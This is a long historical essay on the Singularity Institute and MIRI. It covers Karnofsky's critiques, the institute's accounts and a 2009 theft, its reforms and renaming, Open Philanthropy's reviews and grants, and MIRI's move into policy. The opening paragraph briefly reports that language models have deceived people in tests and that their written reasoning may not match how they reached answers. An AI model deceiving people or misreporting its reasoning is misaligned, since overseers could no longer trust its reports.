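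This lack of understanding is the biggest problem for Karnofsky's case for tools. Modern AI has turned out to be more like Netflix's 107 methods than like Google Maps. Karnofsky wanted people to inspect a tool's reasoning, and he saw no reason to expect trickery from a program without a goal in its code. Language models can write out their reasoning, but what they write does not always match how they reached the answer. Researchers have also found models deceiving people in tests, although no programmer wrote that goal into them.

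The third objection has a mixed record. Useful but limited systems did come first, and their builders made little use of the institute's theory. Companies also train models to be helpful when turning them into products, much as Karnofsky had guessed from Siri. But he was over 90% confident that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter, and AI companies now employ researchers to find out whether their models have goals that nobody intended. Karnofsky later took the danger much more seriously.

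Muehlhauser's argument has held up better than the institute's original one, because AI has improved over years instead of overnight and the problem of controlling it remains. His remark about "a few computers" has not held up, because training the most advanced models now takes enormous data centres, which a government could find much more easily than a program on a desktop computer.

Karnofsky's first objection is untested because nobody has built an AGI from a proof of Friendliness. Developers do get feedback from working models, as he wanted, but experiments on those models can't show for certain how a machine too powerful to correct would behave.

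## Money, management and the reforms, 2009 to 2013

Karnofsky spent half of his 2012 post objecting to the Singularity Institute's research plan and the other half asking whether the organisation was worth supporting. Donors could consider that question without knowing much about AI, and some had already begun by examining the institute's accounts.

### The accounts

American non-profits file annual tax returns that anyone can read. In the spring of 2011 Brandon Reinhart downloaded the Singularity Institute's returns for 2002 to 2009, copied the figures into a spreadsheet and checked whether each year's closing balance matched the next year's opening balance. He had never donated, but he had just promised to pay for somebody to attend the institute's rationality camp and was wondering whether to give more.

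Reinhart published the results in *SIAI—An Examination*. He found two mismatches, one of less than five dollars in 2004 and one of $70,179 between the end of 2005 and the start of 2006. He thought the institute had left some programme costs out of part of a return. Since the later returns added up, he concluded that no money was missing.

At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000. Donations rose sharply in 2006, when it began to attract large donors, and by 2009 its income was well over $600,000. It took in more than it spent in every year except 2008, when it seems to have been using up money left over from 2007. Even so, its reserves would not have paid for a year's work, and it relied heavily on Peter Thiel, who gave $125,000 in 2007. In early 2011 the institute told GiveWell that it had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was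 between a third and a half of the total.

Reinhart had guessed that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000. The 2009 return showed $95,000, but Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had mistakenly included his January 2010 pay. That implies about $88,000 for twelve months. The institute gave GiveWell rougher figures in 2011: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Michael Vassar, about $50,000 for Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, and $36,000 for Anna Salamon. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more as a commercial programmer. He also found that the officers' total pay had fallen since 2006 while the institute's programmes had grown.

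The Singularity Summit surprised him most. He had expected it to lose money, but the institute had begun charging for entry in 2008, and by 2010 the conference was making a small surplus. He called the institute's use of its money "highly efficient" and decided to give more than he had promised.

That is a good answer to anyone who suspected the staff of living comfortably off donors. But a tax return shows what a charity spends on research, not what the research is worth. Reinhart recognised this and asked how donors would check the value of the institute's main research in future. He suggested that the institute break down its programme costs and periodically tell supporters what Yudkowsky and his colleagues were working on.

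### The theft

The 2009 return recorded a theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of the institute's $541,080 budget that year. An early local crime report had put the loss at $51,000, and the institute may have discovered the rest later.

Less Wrong readers learned of the theft from Reinhart's study. One found it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary risk. Another couldn't see why failing to prevent one kind of disaster should embarrass people who worked on a different kind. A third argued that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account, so an institute that studied AGI ought to guard its work as carefully as a laboratory guards dangerous germs. The institute had no dangerous code in 2011, though it hoped to write some. A defender replied that Yudkowsky's AI research was separate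 from everything else, and that people usually accused him of being too secretive about it.

The institute explained the theft slowly, and its explanations did not quite match. Its 2009 return mentioned one contractor and a lawsuit. In 2011 it told readers that the case was criminal and that board members could now watch the bank accounts online. In May 2012 Karnofsky complained that he had still seen no satisfactory statement from the institute about the theft. Muehlhauser replied in July, in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He said that two former employees had taken the money, that courts had ordered both to repay all of it, and that the institute had so far recovered several thousand dollars. He added that the institute now had fewer accounts and that at least three staff members checked them regularly, as did the treasurer, who was neither an employee nor a board member.

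Some of the differences may have arisen because the case was still developing. But the theft had happened about three years earlier, and donors did not get the basic facts in one place until after a charity evaluator complained publicly.

The institute deserves some credit for reporting the theft at all, though this doesn't excuse its weak controls. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone involved in the decision said the board knew that donors would punish it for the disclosure. The board went ahead partly because it felt it owed donors honesty, and partly because people who steal from charities often move on to several more before one of them prosecutes. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. If many charities hide thefts, the institute's public record makes it look worse by comparison.

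In the same comments, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the institute's tax returns, and that California required an audit only once donations reached $2 million a year. The institute was hiring a bookkeeper to get its books ready for an auditor, and he invited worried donors to give money for that purpose.

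### GiveWell's request for achievements

In 2010, Karnofsky commented on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, the short post in which he first declined to recommend the institute. He said he was bothered that the arguments for funding work on existential risk would sound equally good whoever was doing the work and whatever they proposed. He thought projects that expected visible results fairly soon were more likely to succeed, because they gave people a chance to discover their mistakes.

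The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that small chances can be worth taking. For example, voting in an American swing state can be reasonable even though a voter may have only about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election. Karnofsky agreed that a low probability was not a problem in itself. He would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he could not confidently say that the institute's chance of success was above any particular number, however small, so he needed evidence about its people.

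In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme, and others at the institute. According to Karnofsky's notes, they described the following work:

- Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on practical subjects such as diet.
- Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality.
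- Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications.
- Two researchers were preparing work for a conference on AGI hosted by Google.
- The fellows were working on models of Friendliness, and on what the apparent absence of alien civilisations implies about humanity's chances of settling other stars.

All this cost about $500,000 a year. When Karnofsky asked whether more money would let the institute do much more, it said it had no immediate plans for extra funding. Vassar's panel needed money but might end up outside the institute, and the staff were thinking of improving the place where they lived and worked. A team to build Friendly AI might eventually cost several million dollars a year, but the staff were still laying the groundwork for one.

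Karnofsky then asked for something "impressive", meaning an achievement that many people had tried and few had managed, such as a patent, a significant publication or a product that sold. He didn't think the institute's mission strictly required any of these. He argued that people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders could recognise, and that trying would test them against something other than their own intuitions.

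The institute replied that it was already trying to publish in academic journals, and that it had often changed direction before a project could produce results. It gave the example of Flare, the programming language that Yudkowsky had dropped. It was less keen on patents and products, because general knowledge about building AI might help somebody build an unfriendly AI first. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation.

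Translation turned out to be a poor example, because Google researchers first tested the design behind today's language models mainly on translation. The institute's caution was more reasonable than it may have seemed. But the institute had no comparable reason to avoid every kind of outside test, and it had not shown that it had any knowledge worth hiding.

The interview did the institute some harm. The institute claimed to be working on the world's most important problem, yet it couldn't say how it would use more money, and its president's main project was about subjects like diet. One Less Wrong reader said the notes had made him less hopeful about the institute. That December another reader cited the interview in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). Muehlhauser answered that Murray's replies had been "problematic" and that the institute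 had since published its plans. Karnofsky wrote in January 2012 that the institute's representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in spelling out how.

### The case against the organisation

In his May 2012 post, Karnofsky explained that he put so much weight on general competence because the institute was not repeating something that had worked before. Donors had no past results to go by, so they were betting on its people. He added that he liked many of them, especially for their sincere wish to help the world and their preference for being right over being polite.

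Karnofsky's first complaint was that the institute argued badly. It had written a great deal, and one of its main goals was to warn people about AI, but he had never found a clear answer to his basic objections. Muehlhauser agreed in part. He quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Robin Hanson and found that he had very little, even after filling in the missing steps with his best guesses. Muehlhauser's explanation was that there were hundreds of possible objections, and that few people able to answer them would give up a university career for a non-profit's pay. This explains why some objections had no answer, but Karnofsky was asking about the central argument, which the institute had been making for about ten years.

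Karnofsky also thought that such important claims, if well argued, should have won more impressive supporters. People often cited Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as supporters, but after watching both speak at the Summit, Karnofsky suspected they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Muehlhauser agreed that the complaint was broadly true and said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work. A few months earlier, a reader had told him that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Trying harder might have won more endorsements, but it would not by itself have changed those academics' opinion.

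Karnofsky had already made the complaint about feedback loops in the interview. The institute had since published a plan, but he could find no targets in it that would show whether the research was succeeding. The plan had simple goals, such as a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers. He also thought the institute made little effort to engage with people who disagreed with it. Muehlhauser replied that developing products would distract from the main work, and that nobody can get quick feedback on a forecast about the next thirty years. He added that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the same kind of forecast but had published many peer-reviewed papers and won major awards. That example supports Karnofsky's complaint, because it shows a group working on these questions could submit to outside judgement.

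Karnofsky's longest complaint was about rationality. The institute's staff and supporters often implied that they reasoned better than other people, and the institute was setting up a separate group to teach this skill. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them. But he said that good essays about rationality don't prove that their author is rational, just as good essays about basketball don't prove that their author can play. He wanted evidence such as successful companies, major prizes, clear innovations, wealth or power. He suspected that unearned confidence had led the institute to blame its critics' reasoning instead of improving its own arguments, and to hire and listen to people who already agreed with it.

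Muehlhauser answered that psychologists have found that rationality predicts success only weakly. Karnofsky thought it was a strong predictor among people with a good education and no worries about basic needs. Muehlhauser replied that the studies had looked at just such people. A reader thought that Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and most psychologists roughly agreed on what rationality was, but that the psychologists' tests mostly measured resistance to obvious mistakes, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence an estimate. The reader believed that people's practical faults mattered more, and that Karnofsky's skill at avoiding them was a big part of why GiveWell had done better than the institute.

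If, as Muehlhauser's defence implies, rationality does little to make people succeed, donors have less reason to care how rational the staff are. He conceded that the staff, himself included, had often overrated their rationality, and that the leaders had many times been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He quoted the complaint about selective hiring but did not answer it directly.

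Finally, Karnofsky saw little connection between the institute's goal and its staff's daily work. They were supposed to be developing a theory of Friendly AI but seemed to spend most of their time on Less Wrong, rationality training and popular books. Muehlhauser called this objection "pretty easy to answer". He said a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that until very recently the institute could get neither without first building a movement. Its main tools for doing so were the Sequences, the Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky that had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists.

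This was a sensible strategy, but the institute needed to show that it was working. Muehlhauser gave two examples of people the Summit had brought in: Tomer Kagan, a donor who had joined the board, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Both were useful, but neither was a mathematician recruited to the team.

### Whether to reform it or replace it

*SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, by Kaj Sotala, had compared the institute's output with that of its Oxford counterpart. Muehlhauser argued that the institute could do things a university could not, such as running a wiki on AI risk with dozens of part-time contributors or finding gifted young mathematicians through fan fiction, though he did not claim that it matched Oxford's output. Nick Bostrom, who ran the Oxford institute, had said that the two groups helped each other, and that if one were about to close, it would probably be the one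 to fund.

Karnofsky had said that being the only group working on a cause was not enough reason for a donor to support it. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one. It already had donors, attention and staff, and it had learned how to run a charity when the cause sounds like science fiction and there are very few qualified researchers to hire. He admitted that a new group would start without the institute's bad reputation. He also doubted that a fund set up for future grants would always follow its donors' wishes, but withdrew this objection after looking into the companies Karnofsky suggested.

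Karnofsky had tried the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, and did not think they were enough. Wei Dai then asked him what an organisation that met his standard would look like, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money instead. It was a good question, because the case for waiting depended partly on whether a better organisation was likely to appear. Donors who waited could also give to the institute later, once its reforms had produced results.

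### Lack of money or neglect of the basics

Muehlhauser had published a list of reforms in May 2012, within hours of Karnofsky's post. He wrote that before September 2011 the institute had no working database of its donors, no written strategy and almost no record of what its projects cost. Nobody directly managed most of the staff, and many of them hardly knew each other. The institute had ignored its accountant's recommendations. He said all of this had since changed, and he expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He added that the list showed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level, not that it was doing brilliantly.

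Muehlhauser acknowledged that improvements had begun earlier. Since arriving in December 2009, Willey had introduced monthly board meetings and financial reports and had helped cancel programmes that achieved too little for their cost. Yudkowsky replied that the institute could not have made any of these improvements with the money it had in earlier years.

Muehlhauser publicly disagreed with the institute's founder, pointing out that a donor database, a strategic plan, progress reports and records of spending cost very little. Other improvements, such as a new website and proper bookkeeping, cost less than things the institute had already paid for, including Goertzel's AGI research and flats in Berkeley for visiting fellows. Most of the improvements came from a beginner's guide, *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there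 had ever asked for their advice. He said the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

Yudkowsky then said he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He said he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. While he wrote the Sequences and worked on Friendly AI, he had relied on other people to manage the institute, and they had not succeeded either. Donations had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser and take the risk of paying him. Muehlhauser later said a conversation with Yudkowsky had persuaded him that some apparent mistakes had been harder to foresee than he had thought.

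The two explanations are fairly compatible. Neglect led to poor management, and money let the institute survive ten years of it. A former fellow gave some further evidence of neglect, saying that when he first offered to help run the institute, somebody told him that he was "too competent" for that and should start another business instead.

Readers disagreed about what this implied. One, who had watched Wikimedia's charities grow, said that new charities commonly take years to discover things that look obvious afterwards, so the institute had not been unusually foolish. Another asked whether people who had ignored the standard advice on running a charity might also be ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That inference is somewhat hasty, since Yudkowsky had studied AI for years and had never claimed to be a good manager, but the worry is fair because the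 institute presented rationality as a general skill. A third reader was impressed that the institute's leaders had handed control to an untrained intern and let him criticise them openly, and could think of few established organisations that would do the same.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The reforms began before Muehlhauser became director. He recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that as an intern he spent more than a hundred hours working with the staff on the institute's first strategic plan. The institute published the plan in August 2011, and its announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), presented it as part of a wider effort to be more open. By early 2012 the institute was also publishing monthly progress reports.

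Muehlhauser was not sure that openness would help fundraising. He worried that most donors give because they feel warmly towards a charity, and that each extra detail gives them something else to disagree with. There was a little evidence both ways. One supporter said that a single bad argument in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky had lowered his opinion of the institute. But Muehlhauser's long reply prompted one reader to donate $3,000 and another to add $1,100. Another commenter said that the institute could hardly withhold information from its donors while trying to teach people to think more clearly.

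In 2012 the institute moved its rationality training into a separate non-profit, the Center for Applied Rationality. Muehlhauser had supported the move partly because he thought the institute's own staff needed the training. Because the Center could sell its courses, it had a better chance of getting the kind of feedback Karnofsky wanted. Yudkowsky advised donors to fund the Center instead of the institute if they doubted that he could find useful mathematical problems.

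The institute then sold the Singularity Summit, the programme Reinhart had admired most, and changed its own name. Muehlhauser (2013), in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)*, said that the old name would have caused confusion with Singularity University, the Summit's buyer. After some market research, the institute chose a plain name that was easy to spell and would still fit if its activities changed. The new name also suited its move towards technical research. From 2013, according to Timelines Wiki, the institute did less public outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The wiki also credits Muehlhauser with making the organisation more professional and improving its reputation with donors.

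These changes addressed much of Karnofsky's criticism of management and his complaint that the staff spent too little time on research. They also gave the institute a narrower mission, which he had said would be easier for outsiders to judge. Mathematicians could check whether the institute's proofs were correct, while its movement-building had lacked such a test. But a correct proof may still be useless for making a real AI safe, and in 2013 the institute had no way to test whether its proofs would help. It has never promised donors specific results. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) advised people who want to pay for a known product to give the institute less money.

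## What the record from 2013 to 2026 shows

After the Singularity Institute became MIRI and focused on mathematical research, outsiders could judge it by its results. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that it lacked feedback loops, and he later helped provide one. He questioned MIRI's leaders at length in 2013 and 2014, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he was running by then, asked experts to review MIRI's papers.

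### The conversations of 2013 and 2014

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there. Karnofsky opens the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, although he didn't really know what it was.

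Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope that MIRI could give an AGI project a set of results thirty years later that would make its machine safe. Whoever built the machine, whether MIRI or someone else, would need to have designed it for safety from the start. Muehlhauser had further reasons for concentrating on mathematics. Nobody else was doing the work, and it attracted more gifted people and more interest from universities than strategy research did. He also expected that trying to design a Friendly AI would teach him things about strategy that he would never learn by philosophising.

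Much of the argument was about testing. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could make a system very robust, and that AI based on logic was unlikely to reach human level. Yudkowsky agreed that something that works in a thousand trials will very probably work again if the next trial is drawn from the same distribution. But he said this guarantee doesn't cover a program that has worked ten thousand times in simulation and then acts once in the real world, because the distribution is different. Becoming superintelligent, he argued, would change many conditions that nobody had been able to vary before. Steinhardt replied that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked would usually fail to function at all. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had produced working human brains in much that way.

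MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements that all five had approved. Events have since settled some of them, at least in part:

- Steinhardt was right that AI based on logic would not lead the way. The most capable systems of 2026 learn statistically from data.
- Steinhardt and Amodei thought that a machine which answers questions was fairly plausible, and Yudkowsky thought it would be really hard to build. Language models first reached the public as machines that answer questions.
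- Steinhardt and Amodei also thought it should not be too hard to examine such a machine's internal state. Yudkowsky expected the workings of an AI to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later, which is what happened.
- Karnofsky and Amodei thought it fairly easy to get people to take useful action on safety, and Yudkowsky thought it hard. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They went on building more powerful models.

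On 16 January 2014 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again to discuss existential risk in general. In the transcript, MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), they spent much of the first nine pages discovering that they meant different things by the term. Karnofsky meant events that would kill everyone more or less at once. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also included anything that left humanity far short of its potential, such as never settling other planets.

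In Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky thought it a little silly to separate dangers that could kill everyone from other global catastrophes, since any of them might end human progress for good. Yudkowsky objected that a danger with a 90% chance of ruining the future matters ninety times as much as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could know the probabilities that precisely. He said that people who tried to foresee where history was going had a very bad record, and that those who simply did good things had a very good one.

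Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed about the record but worried that even economic growth might do harm. They thought work on Friendliness was harder to divide than work on AI, which many groups can do at the same time, so growth might speed up AI work more than Friendliness work. They were much less sure of this than of the basic danger.

Karnofsky's views had shifted somewhat since 2012. He now called existential risks "a great opportunity" and said they had nowhere near enough funding, though he wanted to look at more causes before deciding how neglected they were. He still complained about people who cited *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's essay on the vast value of the future, as proof that existential risk should come first. The essay does not address whether anyone else is already working on the problem. Yudkowsky agreed with the objection. The three of them thought their only remaining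 disagreement might be about how AI would develop.

### The review of 2016

For its review, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. All five belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the attempt to work out from first principles how an AI should reason and make decisions. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth dealt with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself, as a self-improving AI would have to.

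Amodei, Steinhardt and two other AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah, reviewed four of the results, with two reviewers for each result. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. MIRI was keeping one result confidential at the time, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why MIRI thought it would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

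Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Its reviewer found it technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. The advisers generally did not believe solving MIRI's research problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the solutions were especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

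Amodei and Steinhardt had already argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, so they were hardly neutral, but the professors had no such history. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers, which counts in MIRI's favour. MIRI had also candidly predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. But if MIRI was right, no review of a reasonable length could have counted against it, and donors had no better way to judge its work than Karnofsky had in 2012.

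Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million was defensible. It made the grant partly because its reviewers might be wrong, since so few people were qualified to judge, and partly because MIRI had been writing in detail since 2001 about how to give an AI the right goals, when almost nobody else was. It also wanted to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

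Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often led mainstream AI researchers to dismiss the problem, or to avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. In 2010, multifoliaterose had made a very similar argument based on conversations with mathematicians. Open Philanthropy's opinion carries more weight because it had better contacts in AI and wanted the cause to succeed, but neither had a count of the people put off.

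### Dewey's estimate and the larger grants

Dewey explained his own view in 2017. He had found it hard to get a crisp argument for MIRI's research out of his many conversations with its staff, and settled on this one:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and people may be unable to correct it once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
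3. Even small mistakes in the design are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Researchers should therefore find such an account first.

Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be disastrous. But he could not find a case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped design or repair a working AI. He also thought that if the research were good basic science, more AI researchers would have become enthusiastic about it. He put the chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people building AI at about 20%, if there were little other safety research.

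He then halved the figure because he thought it more promising to train an AI on examples of human reasoning and on people's judgements of the AI's own reasoning. Dewey thought this did not require a perfect understanding of people, since a machine with only a rough idea of what they want can infer that they would not approve of being killed, and can ask them when it is unsure. He still favoured funding some of MIRI's work, because a 10% chance of helping with such a large problem is valuable and few other donors would support the work.

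Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director, replied that he did not expect an AGI's code to need to be free of bugs or literally proved safe. He thought an AGI with a serious flaw would most likely just not work. He thought it also likely that the builders would see that its goals were wrong and not know how to fix them. He was more worried about early decisions that look small and are hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose a way of marking where a piece of text ends that was still causing security holes decades later.

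That position is much more moderate than the Scary Idea that Goertzel attacked in 2010. It is easier to defend and leaves far more room for learning from tests.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed "logical induction" very positively. This result had been confidential in 2016. Logical induction treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a price in a market. It sets the prices so that no trader with a workable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The prices come to reflect patterns in mathematics long before anyone proves the statements.

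The advisers as a group were still sceptical. Open Philanthropy had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which is a good reason for a grant but does not show that the research was working. In 2019 it gave a further $2,652,500 over two years, with its view of the arguments for and against much the same. In 2020 it provided $4.38 million, nearly 60% of what MIRI spent that year. Karnofsky's organisation was now the institute's largest supporter, although in 2012 he had thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating.

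Dewey doubted that builders would use the theory, and so far he has been right, since they train networks that nobody designed from MIRI's principles. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, still counted the approach among the most ambitious and controversial in AI safety. AI companies use human examples and judgements to train their models, which is closer to the method Dewey preferred. It is not yet clear whether that will be enough for machines much more capable than people.

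### Research in private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) said that its aim was "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that researchers were not using logical induction in their programs and were not supposed to. Logical induction mattered because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any such theory.

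Soares gave several reasons for secrecy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people. He also could not tell in advance whether an idea about safety would help somebody build a dangerous AI sooner. Some ideas would be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest and smallest values a rounded number might really have and so makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which became central to machine learning.

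He added that researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms where everyone knew nothing would be shared.

MIRI expected that keeping its research private would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism from researchers elsewhere. Soares thought most of these costs would "probably be paid in full". Anna Salamon, a board member who had once recruited the Visiting Fellows, said that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane", the work of a group "sitting reclusively off by itself". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark of OpenAI thought it useful that one organisation had tried this, because others could see what happened.

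In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "at this point, largely failed". The project had tried to find a new way of building AI that would be easier to understand and direct than training neural networks by trial and error. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some of the staff left. Soares did not know whether they had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

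Outsiders can't judge the work either, because MIRI had published so little of it. Publishing a failed idea at least saves other people from trying it again. The staff did write software to test their intuitions internally. But Soares admitted in 2018 that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, which Karnofsky had warned about.

MIRI gave up on its favourite project after about three years, and it deserves credit for telling its funders plainly that the project had failed. Some of its research stayed public throughout. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published work on how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered, and Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for making AI safe, most of which used ordinary machine learning.

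In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the failed project "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The same employee thought the earlier mathematical research had been a clear success, because its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents behave. This could be true even if the 2016 reviewers judged the papers correctly, since a weak theorem can still introduce useful vocabulary.

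### From mathematics to politics

Hibbard had told the institute in 2003 that only government could make the owners of powerful AI build it safely. MIRI turned to government two decades later, announcing in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably come before research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

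MIRI gave two reasons. It had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, especially after GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was. MIRI still thought political efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

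Yudkowsky's moratorium would need something like the limits and inspections in Hibbard's draft regulation of 2003. Hibbard therefore saw the need for government involvement well before the institute did. But he hoped that officials would supervise the building of superintelligence, while MIRI wants nobody to build it until people understand far more. MIRI's change of mind also doesn't show that a campaign would have worked in 2003, when few politicians had any reason to care.

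One MIRI staff member dissented in the notes to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. This person wanted MIRI to give regulators and AI companies stronger technical arguments, preferably based on experiments. A reader predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. Another asked why MIRI published its main views on Less Wrong instead of in journals, a question critics had raised since before 2012. When somebody answered that journals were too slow, a third reader pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades.

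By the end of 2024, MIRI described its mission as addressing the most serious dangers of smarter-than-human AI, and no longer as building it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel where MIRI's writers and analysts publish AI news and commentary. That summer, MIRI's leaders spoke to company executives and on Fox News, and its Technical Governance Team had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. In October 2026, MIRI updated a memo collecting evidence that China was willing to negotiate about AI. In 2000, Yudkowsky had mentioned China as a place where the project might move to escape American regulation.

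### Whether the first plan was ever a good one

Wei Dai had argued against the original plan since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) rejects the usual defence that nobody could have known how hard Friendliness would be until somebody tried. He thinks people already knew enough to see that the plan was bad, because a small team working quickly and in secret could not have checked its own answer. He cites the same example Karnofsky used in 2012, cryptographic proofs, which sometimes fail even after a whole profession has had years to check them. He also asks who would have caught Yudkowsky's philosophical mistakes if Yudkowsky was the only philosopher on the team. Dai considers it lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short, because he thinks MIRI might well have destroyed the world if they had nearly worked.

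One commenter replied that a team can look for a solution and build nothing unless it finds one. Another argued that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, and that a large government project would have had most of the same problems. MIRI stopped in 2020, which is good evidence that it would hold back when it knew it had no solution. Dai worried about a team that wrongly believes it has a solution, and MIRI never got close enough to test that.

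Dai also suggested that the institute may have hastened the technology it feared. Yudkowsky had given a talk in 2000 that introduced Shane Legg to the idea of AGI, and he later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who invested in the company. The second commenter thought this was a fair criticism of the publicity, but not of the plan to build a Friendly AI, since DeepMind's founders probably did not expect MIRI to build anything powerful. He added that the publicity had also helped create the field of AI safety, and he had mixed feelings about the result. In 2010 multifoliaterose had worried mainly about the people Yudkowsky repelled, but some of those he inspired may have mattered more.

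### Jessica Taylor's account and the charge of insularity

Critics who called the institute insular before 2012 relied mostly on arguments they had seen online. Later evidence came from people who had worked with it. In a January 2014 conversation published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance and poor communication perhaps separated MIRI from other researchers more than the difficulty of its ideas did. He would have started from software failures in ordinary automated systems, and Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little contact with universities and, apart from one new employee, Jessica Taylor, almost no practical experience of machine learning.

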